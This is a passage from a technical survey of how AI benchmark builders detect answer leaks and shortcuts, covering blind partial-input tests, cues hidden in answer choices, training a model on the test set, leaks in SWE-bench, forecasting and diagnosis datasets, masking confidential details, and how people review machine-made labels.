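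These baselines are easier to interpret than one for ARFBench would be, because their extra information specifies what the user wants and a program checks the resulting query. In ARFBench, the incident thread may already include the answer, so a high score from an unrelated model given the thread would confirm only how the oracle read it, not that the engineers were right or that the chart contained the answer.

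Results for individual questions would therefore be more useful than an overall score. One of the AmbiTab datasets keeps a request only if the withheld information helped at least one reference model. Builders of a benchmark like ARFBench could similarly compare models' answers with and without the thread to decide which questions people should check first. If an unrelated model that has the thread disagrees with the answer key, a reviewer should check the label. If models agree with the key only when they have the thread, someone should try to answer the question from the chart alone.

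## Experiments that take the evidence away

Builders can give a model the incident thread to see what the thread adds. They can also remove something that candidates normally see and check how far their scores fall.

### How a partial-input test works

The evaluator removes one part of the input, such as the chart, video, passage or question, and leaves the answer choices and scoring unchanged. A model then answers all the questions again. To interpret the new score, the evaluator has to compare it with the model's score on the full input, with random guessing and with the frequent-choice baseline. On 100 five-choice questions like the one about checkout and cart, a model that gets 20 right without the charts is probably guessing. If it gets 60 right, and no single answer is correct that often, it is using information in the text.

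*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests each question in four versions: complete, without the question, without the image, and with the choices alone. The last version shows whether the choices themselves contain clues. The Polish image benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) includes one test without the image and another without the question.

The method comes from research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that two 2018 papers showed a program given only the second sentence could score well above one that always gives the most common answer. People had written many of those sentences to fit an answer they already knew. If they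 often used the word "nobody" in contradictions, for example, a program could predict the answer from that word alone. An oracle model that writes choices around a known answer could produce similar patterns.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result of a blind test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images, first by asking the original questions without mentioning that the images were missing. They then told the model that there was no image and asked for its best guess, which is a common way to run a blind test. Accuracy was lower in most categories when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, the model did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. A blind test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

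### EgoSchema, a benchmark written from narrations

*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) is a video benchmark built in much the same way as ARFBench, which Xie and colleagues made later. Its clips come from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,670 hours of video from wearable cameras. Human narrators had already written timestamped sentences describing what the wearer did, such as picking up chips from a table. Mangalam and colleagues selected three-minute clips with at least 30 of these sentences.

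GPT-4, Bard and Claude used the narrations to generate three questions per clip, then a correct answer and four distractors for each. The narrations were the privileged context, because candidates would get the video without them.

Two automatic filters followed. The first removed questions containing words carried over from the prompt, such as "timestamp". The second was a blind filter. A model tried to answer from the question and choices alone, and the researchers dropped every question it got right. They knew this would also remove some good questions, since a model guessing among five choices is right a fifth of the time.

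They also tried the reverse, giving a model the narrations and choices but no question. It scored close to the 20% expected by chance, so they left this test out of the final process. The result is surprising because, in the examples printed with the prompts, most distractors are false about the clip, and someone with the narrations could reject them without knowing the question. The low score may be due more to the model or its prompt than to the choices.

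Annotators at a data-labelling company reviewed the remaining questions. They checked that each question was answerable from the video, that the marked answer was right, that every distractor was less correct, and that a person would need at least 30 seconds of the clip to be convinced of the answer. A fifth to a quarter of the questions passed. More than 97% of those passed a second round, which left 5,063. These ratios imply that roughly 21,000 to 26,000 questions entered human review.

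This review appears to have been stricter than ARFBench's, because it explicitly required questions to be answerable from the video. But the reviewers saw which answer was marked as correct, and their instructions told them to expect about 20–25% of the questions to be good. The pass rate was almost the same as that estimate, so it is weak evidence of how many questions were good.

Ten other employees of the company took the finished test. They scored 75.0% with no time limit and 67.0% with one minute per question, including the time to read it. In a sample of 100 questions, however, confirming the answer typically required about 100 seconds of video. People could have skipped through the clips, but the answer choices may also have helped them answer correctly. Mangalam and colleagues did not report testing people without the video.

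### What the blind filter missed

The best video model in the 2023 paper scored 32.1% on EgoSchema, which made the benchmark look very hard. *Understanding Long Videos with Multimodal Language Models* (Ranasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 45.8% for a language model with seven billion parameters that was given no video. A larger model given one frame from the middle of the clip scored 55.8%, while the best comparable method at the time used 180 frames and scored 50.8%.

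These results are for EgoSchema's public subset, which has 500 of the benchmark's roughly 5,000 videos, according to *Language Repository for Long Video Understanding* (2024). Random guessing on 500 questions would usually score within about four points of 20%, so 45.8% is clear evidence that the text helps.

The filter may have missed this for several reasons. It asked a model to guess, while Ranasinghe and colleagues calculated the probability their model assigned to each complete answer and took the most likely one. Their model could also have seen some of the published questions in training.

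The human review may have made the problem worse. Reviewers rejected a question if any distractor was as good as the correct answer, which probably favoured questions whose correct answer stood out. The blind filter ran before this review, so it could not remove such questions. Repeating the blind test after the review would take little effort and would test the final set of questions that candidates answer.

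### Newer tests without images

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks and found that, without the visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them has kept 71% of its accuracy.

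The table shows percentage scores for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. The score with images comes first. The scores without images are calculated from the numbers of correct answers in the same paper.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
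| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 |

The first two benchmarks have five choices per question, so every model is well above chance without the images. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score with images and the lowest without them. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, but the table has two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. One model's score without images therefore can't be used in place of another's. MMMU-Pro's builders had already removed questions that language models could answer from the text, yet newer models still answer almost half of the remaining questions correctly without images.

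A model trained to answer without the images can do much better. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on them. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Not every benchmark has this weakness. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest version of each question. On the video benchmark *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), five text-only models averaged close to the 20% expected by chance, while people scored about 90% on a sample of the questions.

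Removing everything visual can also miss a shortcut that removing only part of it would reveal. In *Apollo*, Zohar, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave ten open models the full video, a single frame or only text. On NExT-QA, a benchmark meant to test understanding of events over time, the models did nearly as well with one frame as with the full video. People who write chart questions could similarly erase the lines but keep the axes, which would expose the date shortcut in ARFBench's paired questions.

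Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on people. They chose 3,000 questions from three benchmarks that most people could answer with the full input, then gave each question to five people without the image and to five without the question text. If at least three of the five answered correctly, the researchers counted the remaining input as sufficient. This sorted the questions into four groups: either input alone is enough, only the image is enough, only the text is enough, or both are needed.

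Models' scores on the reduced versions predicted these groups poorly. Using the scores directly put 41.5% of the questions in the right group, compared with 25% by chance, and the researchers' own statistical method reached 61.3%. The human labels also have weaknesses. One published question has only two choices, so the majority of five people guessing would be right half the time. Still, the results are a reason to let models flag suspicious questions and have people decide what to do with them.

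### How choices give away the answer

In EgoSchema, length may be one of the clues. Two of its prompts include an instruction to make wrong answers "significantly longer than correct answers", perhaps to offset a tendency to lengthen the correct answer with qualifications. A candidate could then do well by picking the shortest choice. Six complete sets of choices appear with the prompts, and the correct answer has the fewest words in three of them, compared with about one expected by chance. Six examples are too few to establish a pattern, and another prompt calls for answers of similar length. Running a script that always picks the shortest choice would show how well this strategy works on the whole benchmark.

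The tone of the answer options can also be a clue. In one of these examples, a man plays the guitar in an apartment while the camera wearer looks around. The correct answer says that the two have a casual, friendly relationship. The distractors describe them as strangers, lovers, business associates discussing a transaction, or an intruder and his victim. Anyone who assumes that most home videos are uneventful would choose correctly without watching.

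Distractors that are variants of the truth can point to it by elimination. Suppose the oracle model changes one part of "checkout at 14:10" at a time and writes these five choices:

- checkout at 14:10
- checkout at 14:25
- checkout at 14:40
- cart at 14:10
- search at 14:10

Checkout and 14:10 each appear three times, and only the correct answer combines them. The original version of the question avoided this by pairing each service with each time and adding "no service did". ARFBench's questions about which channels are anomalous could have this weakness, because their choices are combinations of three channel names.

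The correct answer can also be the one that looks least like the others. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Turner and Kurzeja, which found that picking the "odd one out" worked well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Chandak and colleagues' own small model, trained to answer from the choices alone, scored 83% on a newer version of that test.

An oracle with privileged context might also reveal the answer through the level of detail in the choices. It has read what happened to checkout but has to invent what happened to cart, so the true choice may be more specific. The evidence for this cue is only indirect. Asadi and colleagues suspect that hidden biases in model-written questions help models answer without the images, but they do not measure individual cues.

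A question can rule out most of its answer choices. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture question asking which object has a green blanket on its back: a bicycle, car, horse or building. People could answer "horse" without seeing the picture, and they could also answer without reading the question because horses dominate the picture.

Models can succeed this way through legitimate inference. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models only the answer choices and asked them to work out the missing question. One model saw "kidney, heart, gill, skin", inferred that the question asked which organ a fish is most likely to have, and chose gill. That takes knowledge of biology, which the test was presumably meant to measure. On a chart-reading test, though, even a clever inference from the choices doesn't show whether the candidate can read a chart.

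### Training a model on the test set

An ordinary blind test shows only what a model can already do without the evidence. Brown and colleagues propose that designers also check what a model could learn from the benchmark's own patterns. The title is deliberately provocative, since training on test questions is normally cheating. Here the designer does it before release, and the trained model is thrown away afterwards. The procedure has six steps:

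1. Take the text of every question and its choices, along with the answer key, and leave out the images.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups.
3. Train a small language model on the text and answers of four groups.
4. Test it on the fifth group and record how much probability it gives to each correct answer. A high figure marks a question that may be answerable without the image.
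5. Repeat until each group has been the test group once, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. Every question then has a score from a copy that never trained on it.
6. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before training. The difference is what it learned from patterns in the test, as opposed to what it already knew.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a model from 2024. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, on one graphics processor. The scores below are percentages, and the gains were calculated from unrounded scores.

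| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, generate their questions from templates, as ARFBench does. Some patterns in the answers are easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear.

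An ordinary blind test would have missed much of this. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that models could answer blind. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, training on its text barely improved the model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge.

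A model being tested has no access to the answer key, but it can learn the same patterns from training questions made by the same process. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not depend on the video.

Designers can rewrite the flagged questions, balance the answers or delete questions. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote rules based on patterns in the answers and used them to delete 2,768 questions, more than half. The trained video model's score without video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered.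 On MMMU, where they had found few patterns to remove, deleting 100 flagged questions changed the gap no more than random deletion typically did.

The results depend on the set-up. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns. A simpler program that used hand-picked question features flagged largely different questions for removal. Related questions can also end up on both sides of the split, which lets the model learn facts about a particular scene. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene together, the language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0 points, but the simpler program's score dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%.

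For ARFBench, this would mean keeping all questions from one incident in the same group. Pairs of series from different incidents complicate that, because each pair belongs to two incidents.

### What low scores and filters can hide

Even this method can only reveal shortcuts that the chosen model learns. Without the video, one version of Llama 3.1 scored 8.67% on *Ego-EXTRA* and a larger version scored 26.65%. Someone who had tried only the smaller version would have seen no sign that the text could help. Brown and colleagues point out that a test that removes the image cannot find a clue that works only in combination with the image.

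Filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly without the evidence also biases the test against that model. Suppose a benchmark has 100 five-choice questions about charts, and the text contains no clues. Two models can each read 60 of the charts and guess on the other 40, so each can expect to score 68%. The builder runs the first model without the charts and deletes the 20 questions it happens to get right. If that model makes the same guess whenever it can't read a chart, the filter removes all its lucky guesses, and it scores 48 out of 80, or 60%. The second model guesses independently and still scores 68% on average, so the filter has created an eight-point gap between two equally good models.

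*MM-Ego* (2024) reports that one model's accuracy on a video benchmark fell from 65.45% to 47.32% after removing questions that models could answer without the video. Some of the drop probably reflects real shortcuts, but the filtering method itself causes some of it.

Asadi and colleagues tested three candidate models without the image and removed every question that at least one of them got right. If the models guessed independently among five choices, this rule would delete 49% of a benchmark whose questions all require the image. It deleted 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, which is below chance. The second- and third-placed models also swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

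Zohar and colleagues used a milder rule, removing a question only if more than half of their ten models could answer it from the text or a single frame, so one model's lucky guesses matter much less. A benchmark builder could also filter with models that won't be evaluated on the benchmark, and have a reviewer check the flagged questions before deleting any.

### Free-form answers

Removing the answer choices removes every clue they contain. Chandak and colleagues recommend having candidates write their own answers and having a model compare them with a reference answer. They argue that multiple-choice questions test only whether a candidate can tell the right answer from a few wrong ones. Mangalam and colleagues chose multiple choice for EgoSchema in 2023 because the popular automatic scores for free text were known to be poor. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that free-form tests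 have since become more practical, thanks to grading models that are given the reference answer.

Free-form answers can still be predictable. About half of VSI-Bench's questions ask for a number and offer no choices. After training on the text, the blind model gained 21.9 points on these, compared with 13.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the scoring gives partial credit for close numbers. But if most rooms are of similar size and most counts are 2, a model can do well without being given choices.

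Answers to ARFBench's questions about start times and magnitudes could be plain numbers, counted as correct if they fall within a set margin. A program could grade them, and distractors would no longer affect how hard the questions are. This wouldn't help much with the yes-or-no questions, where the same answer is nearly always right.

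## Audits of released text for answers and confidential details

Running a model without the charts shows whether the remaining text helps it, but does not identify which words help. Auditors can look for those words in the captions, questions and choices that candidates receive. They can also search for details that the data's owner wants to keep private, although removing them can make a question unanswerable.

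### File names in bug reports

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real bug reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. A candidate receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Issues resemble incident threads because their writers describe symptoms, guess at causes and sometimes post a fix.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, audited 199 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened. They gave models the simpler task of naming up to three files that the accepted fix had changed, so a correct file name in the issue gives away the answer. The name or full path of at least one correct file appeared word for word in 63 of the 199 issues (31.7%).

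Correct file names appeared about as often in similar issues outside the benchmark. The researchers matched each issue with one from the same project that was not in SWE-bench, with a similar date and length and a fix that changed a similar number of files. A correct file name appeared in 57 of these 199 controls (28.6%). In 41 pairs only the benchmark issue had a leak, in 35 only the control did, and in 22 both did. If leaks were equally likely in both groups, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 41 to 35 more than half the time. File names therefore seem to be common in bug reports generally, perhaps because people paste in error messages that list them. A candidate can still copy the name, but these leaks would do little to explain why a model does better on SWE-bench than on similar bugs elsewhere.

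The true rates are probably higher, because the search found only exact copies. An issue might mention a function that exists in only one file, which would reveal the file to anyone who knows the project. However, the file name is only a small part of the answer in SWE-bench's own task, which requires the candidate to write the fix. The researchers also searched for substantial lines of code from the accepted fix. In only 18 of the 199 pairs did at least one of the two issues contain such a line, so at most 9% of the benchmark issues had this more serious leak.

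Removing every pair with a leaked file name eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark issues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed. This removed 76% of the pairs from the scikit-learn project but only 27% of those from Sphinx. Scores on the remaining pairs therefore measure performance on shorter issues from a different mix of projects. Replacing the file names with general phrases would keep the long issues in the sample, but it would also remove information that a developer fixing the bug would have had.

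### Earlier audits of SWE-bench

Two audits from 2024 looked for whole solutions. *Agentless* (2024) covers SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The issue contained the exact code of the accepted fix in 4.3% of tasks and described the exact steps in another 9.7%. In a further 5.0%, the issue proposed a different fix from the accepted one.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher rate, but counted leaks only among tasks a model had solved. SWE-Agent, a program that let GPT-4 search and edit code, had passed the tests on 251 tasks from the full benchmark. For 82 of them (33%), the solution was in the issue or its comments. The share was almost the same for solved tasks in Lite (18 of 54) and Verified (37 of 112).

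Combining the two audits gives a rough idea of how much the leaks helped. If both teams counted the same tasks in Lite as leaked, GPT-4 solved 18 of the 42 leaked tasks (43%) and 36 of the other 258 (14%). The leaks may not explain all of that difference, because a bug may be easier to fix anyway if the person reporting it could already describe the solution.

Aleithan and colleagues included issue comments in their audit because they believed that models receive them. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model gets only the original issue text and the code. A solution in the comments then isn't a leak, so auditors need to search exactly what the models being tested will see.

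The corrected score in the 2024 audit also overstates the effect of leaks. Aleithan and colleagues lowered GPT-4's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97% by no longer counting 195 tasks as solved. Only 82 of these had leaked solutions. Another 78 passed because the tests were too weak, and for the remaining 35 the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. The calculation also counts every leaked task as a failure, although GPT-4 might have solved some of them without the leak. It would be fairer to remove all leaked tasks from the benchmark, whether or not the model solved them.

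The researchers then built a new set from issues written from November 2023 onwards, leaving out any that contained a solution. SWE-bench Verified nevertheless remained a standard measure until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons did not include leaked solutions in the issue text. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the issue never mentions. This is the opposite of a leak, because candidates need information they don't receive.

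OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Unlike an answer leaked in an item's text, which helps any candidate that reads the item until someone removes it, training exposure helps only the models that had it and can persist after the text has changed.

### Verdicts in supposedly neutral evidence

A model that writes the evidence as well as the answer key has more chances to leak the answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents. The model wrote the instructions, the files candidates would consult, the reference solution and the grading criteria.

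One of these benchmarks tested whether candidates would notice when authors had dodged a reviewer's request or only partly met it. Under its instructions, the evidence files were supposed to be tables and figures, but one file included a note that the table left out two models "as requested". The note gave away an omission that candidates should have found by comparing the request with the table. An oracle model could make the same mistake with the invented incident by adding a note under the chart that cart's errors began after checkout's.

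The benchmark's specification gave an expected score below 0.6 for baseline models, but they reached the ceiling. A reviewing model had read the files and reported that they contained "oracle verdicts", meaning the answers in the key. On their own, the high scores could also have meant that the tasks were too easy.

The same research includes a run without human direction in which Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions of a benchmark. The reviewing model rejected the first version on all five quality criteria but the third on only two, a difference that the scores could not show. This is limited evidence about how often such leaks occur, because the reviewer was also Muse Spark 1.1 and its comment on the evidence files is a single example rather than a human audit that measured a leak rate.

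### Forecasting questions written from later news

Builders of forecasting datasets often write questions about past events from news reports that candidates have not seen, which makes those reports the privileged context. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-v3 to write such questions from about 248,000 articles. These questions were for training models, but a benchmark made the same way would have the same problem of answer leakage.

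Although the prompts included explicit instructions to avoid leaks, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. The researchers first used another model, Llama 4 Maverick, to find revealing passages and either replace the specific details with general ones or reject the question. This dealt with about 90% of the cases. A simple program then discarded any question that still contained an exact copy of the answer.

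The second filter takes almost no compute and catches the model's oversights, but it can miss a paraphrase. For example, the answer to a question about who will become Ukraine's prime minister is Yulia Svyrydenko. Background text that described the economy minister as the only nominee would give away the answer without naming her.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved after training on 30,000 filtered for leaks. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered questions taught the model shortcuts.

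They also gave a larger Qwen3 model the source article along with each question, and it matched the answer key 95% of the time. This privileged baseline supports the labels, but any answer left in a question would also have raised the score.

Candidates that can search the web may find the answer even when the question doesn't reveal it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that when searches were restricted to dates before a cutoff, at least one result directly revealed the answer for 41.0% of questions on Google and 54.8% on DuckDuckGo. The researchers also measured forecasts on 93 yes-or-no questions with such a leak, using the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with results that contained no later information, and 0.108 with results that leaked strongly.

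A filter can remove most of these results. *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses such a filter. A model audited 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found that 137 (1.37%) stated a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had cleared. Given the sample's size, the model could still have missed about 30 leaks among all the results it cleared.

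The risk per question is higher than the rate per result because a candidate can read many results for one question. If leaks were spread at random, a candidate that read 50 of these results would have an even chance of seeing at least one later fact, although that fact might not reveal the answer.

### Diagnosis cases written with hindsight

Leaks are harder to define in medicine, because a patient's symptoms are supposed to point to the diagnosis. Many diagnosis benchmarks use cases based on discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes one such benchmark, which is filtered by asking a model whether the case summary directly contains the diagnosis.

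*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) recreated this process with records of emergency hospital admissions. A model wrote the summaries, and the filter rejected 34.6% of them for stating the diagnosis. Of the summaries that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word. Some of these words may be legitimate, since patients often arrive with a known condition such as cancer.

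The audit prompt in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) is broader. It covers exact names, synonyms, abbreviations such as "MI" for myocardial infarction, and uncertain mentions such as "rule out" followed by a disease. It explicitly exempts symptoms and test results that only suggest a diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by having four models diagnose the same 1,053 patients from different texts. The models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. One text was a reconstruction of what staff could have known when the patient arrived, based on the first emergency assessment and earlier medical history. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

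| Text given to the models | As written | Diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| Reconstruction of the patient's arrival | 25.4 | 21.4 |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7 | 36.1 |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3 | 41.7 |

Accuracy was about 14 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and deleting diagnosis terms from both texts barely changed this gap. Style explains little of the gap, because rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative added only 1.5 points. The gap was 11 points when the researchers repeated the test with other patients from the same records.

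The remaining clues include words such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. A patient could have reported this on arrival, or a doctor who knew the diagnosis could have chosen to emphasise it. It is impossible to tell which from the hospital's records, because they don't include doctors' bedside notes. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The summaries also raised the scores of six interactive agents but barely changed their ranking.

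The same audit found very little leakage through simulated test results, a source that benchmark builders guard closely. A simulator makes up these results when an agent orders a test that the patient never had. Telling five simulators the diagnosis changed how strongly their laboratory results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points. The answering models that Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested leaked more, perhaps because they replied in free text.

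For incident questions, this suggests that searching for the name of the failed service isn't enough. A caption writer who has read the thread (ARFBench's hadn't) might describe only the measurements that turned out to matter.

### Replacing names with descriptions

ARFBench's captions must also leave out confidential information. Xie and colleagues' published caption prompt prohibits the names of services and regions, other internal identifiers, and environment types such as development or staging. The model should use phrases such as "selected workloads" or "target environment" instead. If a query uses only a few tags to filter or group the data, the caption can list them, but it should summarize longer lists.

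The published captions still reveal some details of Datadog's systems. Several name the software involved, including PostgreSQL, Kafka and Kubernetes, which is probably harmless because many companies use these products. One caption mentions a "production datacenter", although the prompt prohibits environment types. This detail would not help an outsider much on its own either, but it suggests that the captioning model sometimes broke the rules and that the human reviewers did not correct every violation.

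Dates may reveal more than names. The correct answer to one published question is 07:20 on 18 March 2025. Someone with another record of the same failure, such as a public status notice, might match the two by time and work out which service the caption describes. Searching the captions for names would not reveal this risk.

### What remains after a model masks the text

Experiments on other text show that models miss some of the details they are supposed to hide. Gaddi, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *CyberMaskQA*, made 250 multiple-choice questions about computer security, with invented logs and company policies as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced usernames, addresses and other sensitive details with labels for their type, using definitions of the labels and three human-written examples.

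People then found 115 masking failures that needed correcting. The questions contain 2,141 labelled details, so the failure rate is about 5% if each failure involved one detail. If each failure was in a different question, the failures affected 46% of the questions. Gaddi and colleagues don't specify how they counted the failures. Many had a common source, because the questions were variations on 30 basic scenarios and a detail the model missed in one scenario could reappear in all its variations. A benchmark built from templates could repeat a mistake in the same way, but correcting the template early would prevent many failures.

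Smaller models that can run on a company's own computers face a trade-off between missing sensitive details and masking harmless ones. Ministral-3-8B masked 92.5% of the sensitive details on average, but about 38% of what it masked did not need masking. Models did well with fixed-format details such as file paths but had more trouble with incident numbers and team names. In one question, a Llama model masked harmless action labels such as "LoginSuccess" but left the network addresses visible.

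A string search like the one that found leftover answers in the forecasting questions is an easy safeguard. A company already has a list of its internal service names, so it could search every caption for them.

A builder can also test the audit itself by planting mistakes. Gaddi and colleagues put errors into ten entries and had models review them. GPT-5.2 Instant missed three of the errors, while Gemini 3 Flash caught them all. These errors were in questions, answers and explanations, but a builder could test for leaks of confidential details in the same way, by adding confidential names to 20 captions and counting how many the auditor misses.

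These counts include only details left in the text, not those a reader could infer from it. Someone whose username is masked can still be identified if the log shows that they are the company's only contractor in Berlin. The medical table gives a rough idea of how much can be inferred. Deleting the diagnosis terms from the summaries lowered the models' accuracy by less than four points. The text of a diagnosis case is meant to help identify the illness, so this isn't a privacy failure, but it shows how little deleting names can hide.

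A direct test for ARFBench would be to give the captions and a list of Datadog's services to someone who knows the company only from public sources, then count how many captions they match to the right service. For the shop's three services, guessing would give one correct match on average. Repeating the test with a former employee would show how well the captions hide the services from someone with inside knowledge.

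### When the identifying detail is also evidence

Some confidential details can't be deleted, because candidates need them to answer. In one CyberMaskQA question, an inactive customer in Paris wants a company to delete personal data. The company's policy allows this for inactive customers in the EU. If "Paris" is replaced with a location label, candidates can no longer tell whether the policy applies. Replacing it with "a city in the EU" would hide the location fairly well and keep the question answerable.

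Replacing confidential names with labels can also remove relationships that a question depends on. To decide whether an employee may open a database, a candidate might have to find the employee's group in one file and the group's permissions in another. If every group has the same label, the candidate can't match the two files. Numbered labels such as "group 1" and "group 2" would solve this, provided that each group keeps its number throughout the question.

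A builder could also shift all the dates in an incident by the same amount, which would keep the order of events and the time between them. Shifting them by whole weeks would also preserve weekly patterns, which can matter when candidates have to judge whether a change in a chart is unusual. If a question covers two incidents, both would have to shift by the same amount to keep the gap between them.

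Placeholders can give away an answer. Zhu and colleagues warn that masking diagnosis names with placeholders created a cue for programs that classify the text. The same could happen with the invented incident if a builder masked the name of the failed service but not the other two. Masking all three names avoids the problem.

Audits are hardest when the relationship between services is itself confidential. Candidates may need to know that the cart service sends requests to the checkout service, but a map of which services depend on each other could help an attacker. If no general description can preserve the necessary evidence without exposing the system, the builder has to drop the question or keep it in a private version of the benchmark.

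It is hard to estimate how many questions masking would spoil. Gaddi and colleagues tested how well models answered questions and how well they masked text as separate tasks, so their results don't include accuracy on the masked questions. Models that answered better tended to mask worse, but this is weak evidence of a conflict between the two skills, because the study tested only four models and one lost marks for writing explanations instead of a single letter.

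A builder can check for questions that masking has made unanswerable by having people answer the final version from the chart alone. A reviewer who approved an earlier version may have relied on a service name or date that candidates won't see.

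## Studies of people checking machine-made labels

Many benchmark builders report that people verified their labels. How much assurance this gives depends on what those people saw, and in what order.

### Four review designs

The simplest design is to show a reviewer the proposed label and ask for a correction if it is wrong. ARFBench's reviewers apparently worked this way, with access to the incident reports. In a blind review, the reviewer has the same material but writes down an answer before seeing the proposed label, then compares the two. Several people can also review each question independently. Reviewers can also answer using only what candidates see, which excludes the incident thread.

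The table shows which failures each design can catch. All the designs except the candidate's view assume that reviewers have the thread.

| Design | False label | Unanswerable question | Leaked answer | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a visible label | Some, mainly obvious mistakes | Rarely | Only if reviewers look for it | Only if reviewers look for it |
| Answer blind, then compare | More, but not mistakes in the thread itself | Rarely | Only if reviewers look for it | Only if reviewers look for it |
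| Several independent reviewers | One person's slips, but not mistakes they all make | Rarely | More often, if they look for it | More often, if they look for it |
| Answer from the candidate's view | Raises suspicion, but cannot settle the matter | Yes | No | Only if reviewers know the company |

A reviewer who sees only what the candidate sees may miss the keyed answer because the label is false, the chart doesn't contain the answer, or the reviewer misread the chart. Someone who can read the thread then has to find out which. This design also finds leaks poorly, since a caption that names the failed service helps the reviewer as much as a model. To expose the leak, the builder would have to remove the chart as well.

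In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), two people who had not helped make the answer key receive the same instructions as the model, so their view is close to the candidate's. If they make the same mistakes as the model, the task itself is probably ambiguous.

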